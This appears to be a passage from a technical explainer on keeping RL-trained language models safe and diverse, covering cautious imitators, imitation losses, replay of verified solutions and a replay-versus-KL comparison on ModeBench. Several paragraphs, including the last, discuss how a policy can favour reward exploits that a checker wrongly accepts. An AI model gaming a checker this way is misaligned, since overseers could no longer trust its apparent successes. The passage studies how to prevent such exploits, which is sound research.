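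One way to build such an imitator is to give each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of the person gives it. Suppose two accounts fit the data so far. One predicts action A with probability 0.9 and B with 0.1, and the other predicts A with 0.6 and C with 0.4. The cautious imitator chooses A with probability 0.6 and asks for help with probability 0.4. It gives B and C zero probability, so an agent with a finite KL divergence from this imitator can't choose either, however high their reward.

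In theory this closes the gap that an optimiser could exploit, and the imitator's formal guarantees carry over to the agent. The ideal version is as intractable as the Bayesian imitator it replaces, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it experimentally. It also needs someone available to answer and a good way to decide which accounts are still plausible. Including too many would make the agent ask constantly, and excluding the true one would remove the protection.

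In unfamiliar situations, Rudner and colleagues loosen the penalty so that the reward can take over, while Cohen and colleagues tighten it so that a person can take over. A robot hand learning to open a simulated door needs the looser penalty, because its reward is reliable and its mistakes are harmless. Tightening the penalty makes more sense when a mistake could be serious and nobody fully trusts the reward.

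### Training on the examples directly

A developer can also use demonstrations without first learning a reference policy, by adding an imitation loss to the objective:

```
J(π) = E[ r(a) ] + β · E_D[ log π(a) ]
```

The first average is over the policy's own samples and the second is over the examples D. As in supervised fine-tuning, the imitation loss amounts to a forward KL penalty with the examples as the reference.

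This matters most for good answers that the policy has almost stopped giving. In the three-answer example, suppose the policy answers C one time in a million and B nearly all the rest. A reverse KL penalty towards the starting model is averaged over the policy's own samples, so its average push on C's logit is about 0.000013β. If half the examples show C, the imitation loss pushes C's logit up by 0.5β, which is about 40,000 times as strong.

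But an imitation loss doesn't rule out any behaviour. As with other forward KL penalties, the best policy can favour an exploit that no expert would use, if the exploit earns more reward than the demonstrated behaviour. A reverse KL penalty towards the experts' true policy would rule out the exploit. If the penalty used a learned model of the experts instead, its effect would depend on how much probability the model assigns to the exploit.

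### Replaying verified solutions

Replay applies the imitation loss to a model's own past successes, so nobody has to write demonstrations. The specification comes from the program that checks answers. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, designed a version that preserves different ways of solving the same problem:

1. The model samples answers to a training problem, and a program determines which are right and which kind of solution each one uses.
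2. When a new kind of solution appears, the program stores one example of it, up to 16 per problem.
3. At each update, the program picks the stored examples for one problem, in rotation, and raises the average log probability per token of each example. Every kind of solution gets equal weight.
4. The usual reinforcement learning update continues alongside this.

Weighting stored solutions equally breaks the feedback loop, because the model rehearses a common solution no more than a rare one. In a test with a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, equal weighting gave almost the same pass@8 as weighting solutions by how often the model found them, but produced about 0.32 more kinds of solution per problem in eight attempts. Rehearsing successes therefore seems to improve accuracy under either weighting, while equal weighting adds variety.

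d'Aliberti and colleagues measured variety as the chance that two right answers to the same problem use different solutions. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of task: colouring graphs, a number puzzle called Countdown, Python programming, algebra where the steps count as part of the solution (MathIR), and choosing ingredients that meet nutritional targets (PantryPlan).

### Replay against a KL penalty

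In October 2026 d'Aliberti and colleagues compared replay with a KL penalty towards the starting model. They added each to Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, and trained the half-billion-parameter model. Both methods used the same number of updates and new samples. They tried six values of β between 0.001 and 0.3. The table shows two of the tasks at β = 0.3.

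| Task | Method | Variety | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan | replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR | replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

The KL penalty worked well on PantryPlan because the starting model already gave varied answers, with a variety score of 0.91 before training. It also did better than replay on the Python tasks. On MathIR, the starting model had little variety to preserve, and the strong penalty kept the model from learning the task. Replay did better than the penalty on graph colouring at every β tested. Averaged over the three tasks where the starting model's variety could be measured, a KL penalty strong enough to match replay's variety gave lower accuracy than replay.

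The results fit the fact that a KL penalty can preserve only the variety in the reference, whereas replay is limited to the solutions that the model happens to find. A capable reference may have little variety. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved harder graph-colouring problems in all 1,024 attempts, but 95% of pairs of right answers to the same problem used the same colouring. A KL penalty towards such a model would preserve both its high accuracy and its narrow range of solutions.

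Replay also helps a model learn, so the comparison doesn't only measure how well each method preserves variety. In the runs without replay, only 14% of groups in graph colouring and 1.5% in Python mixed right and wrong answers, and Dr.GRPO can learn only from such groups. Replay still provides a gradient in the other groups, whereas a KL penalty towards the starting model adds no information about which answers are right. Much of the accuracy gap on MathIR could come from this extra training.

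Replay's benefits were smaller outside ModeBench. On 21 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, eight of them used for training, replay raised the share of correct answers during training by only 1.4 percentage points. On standard mathematics benchmarks, where the checker tests only the final answer, the program can store only one solution per problem. Replay still recovered much of the coverage that Dr.GRPO had lost. On one set of contest problems, pass@32 fell from 87.5% to 76.7% after ordinary training, but only to 85.0% with replay.

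The method also needs a checker that can tell one kind of solution from another, which is hard to build for essays or open-ended advice. Even then, the checker's approval covers only part of what we want from a solution. If the checker accepts an exploit as a right answer, the program will store it as another kind of solution and replay it as often as the legitimate ones.
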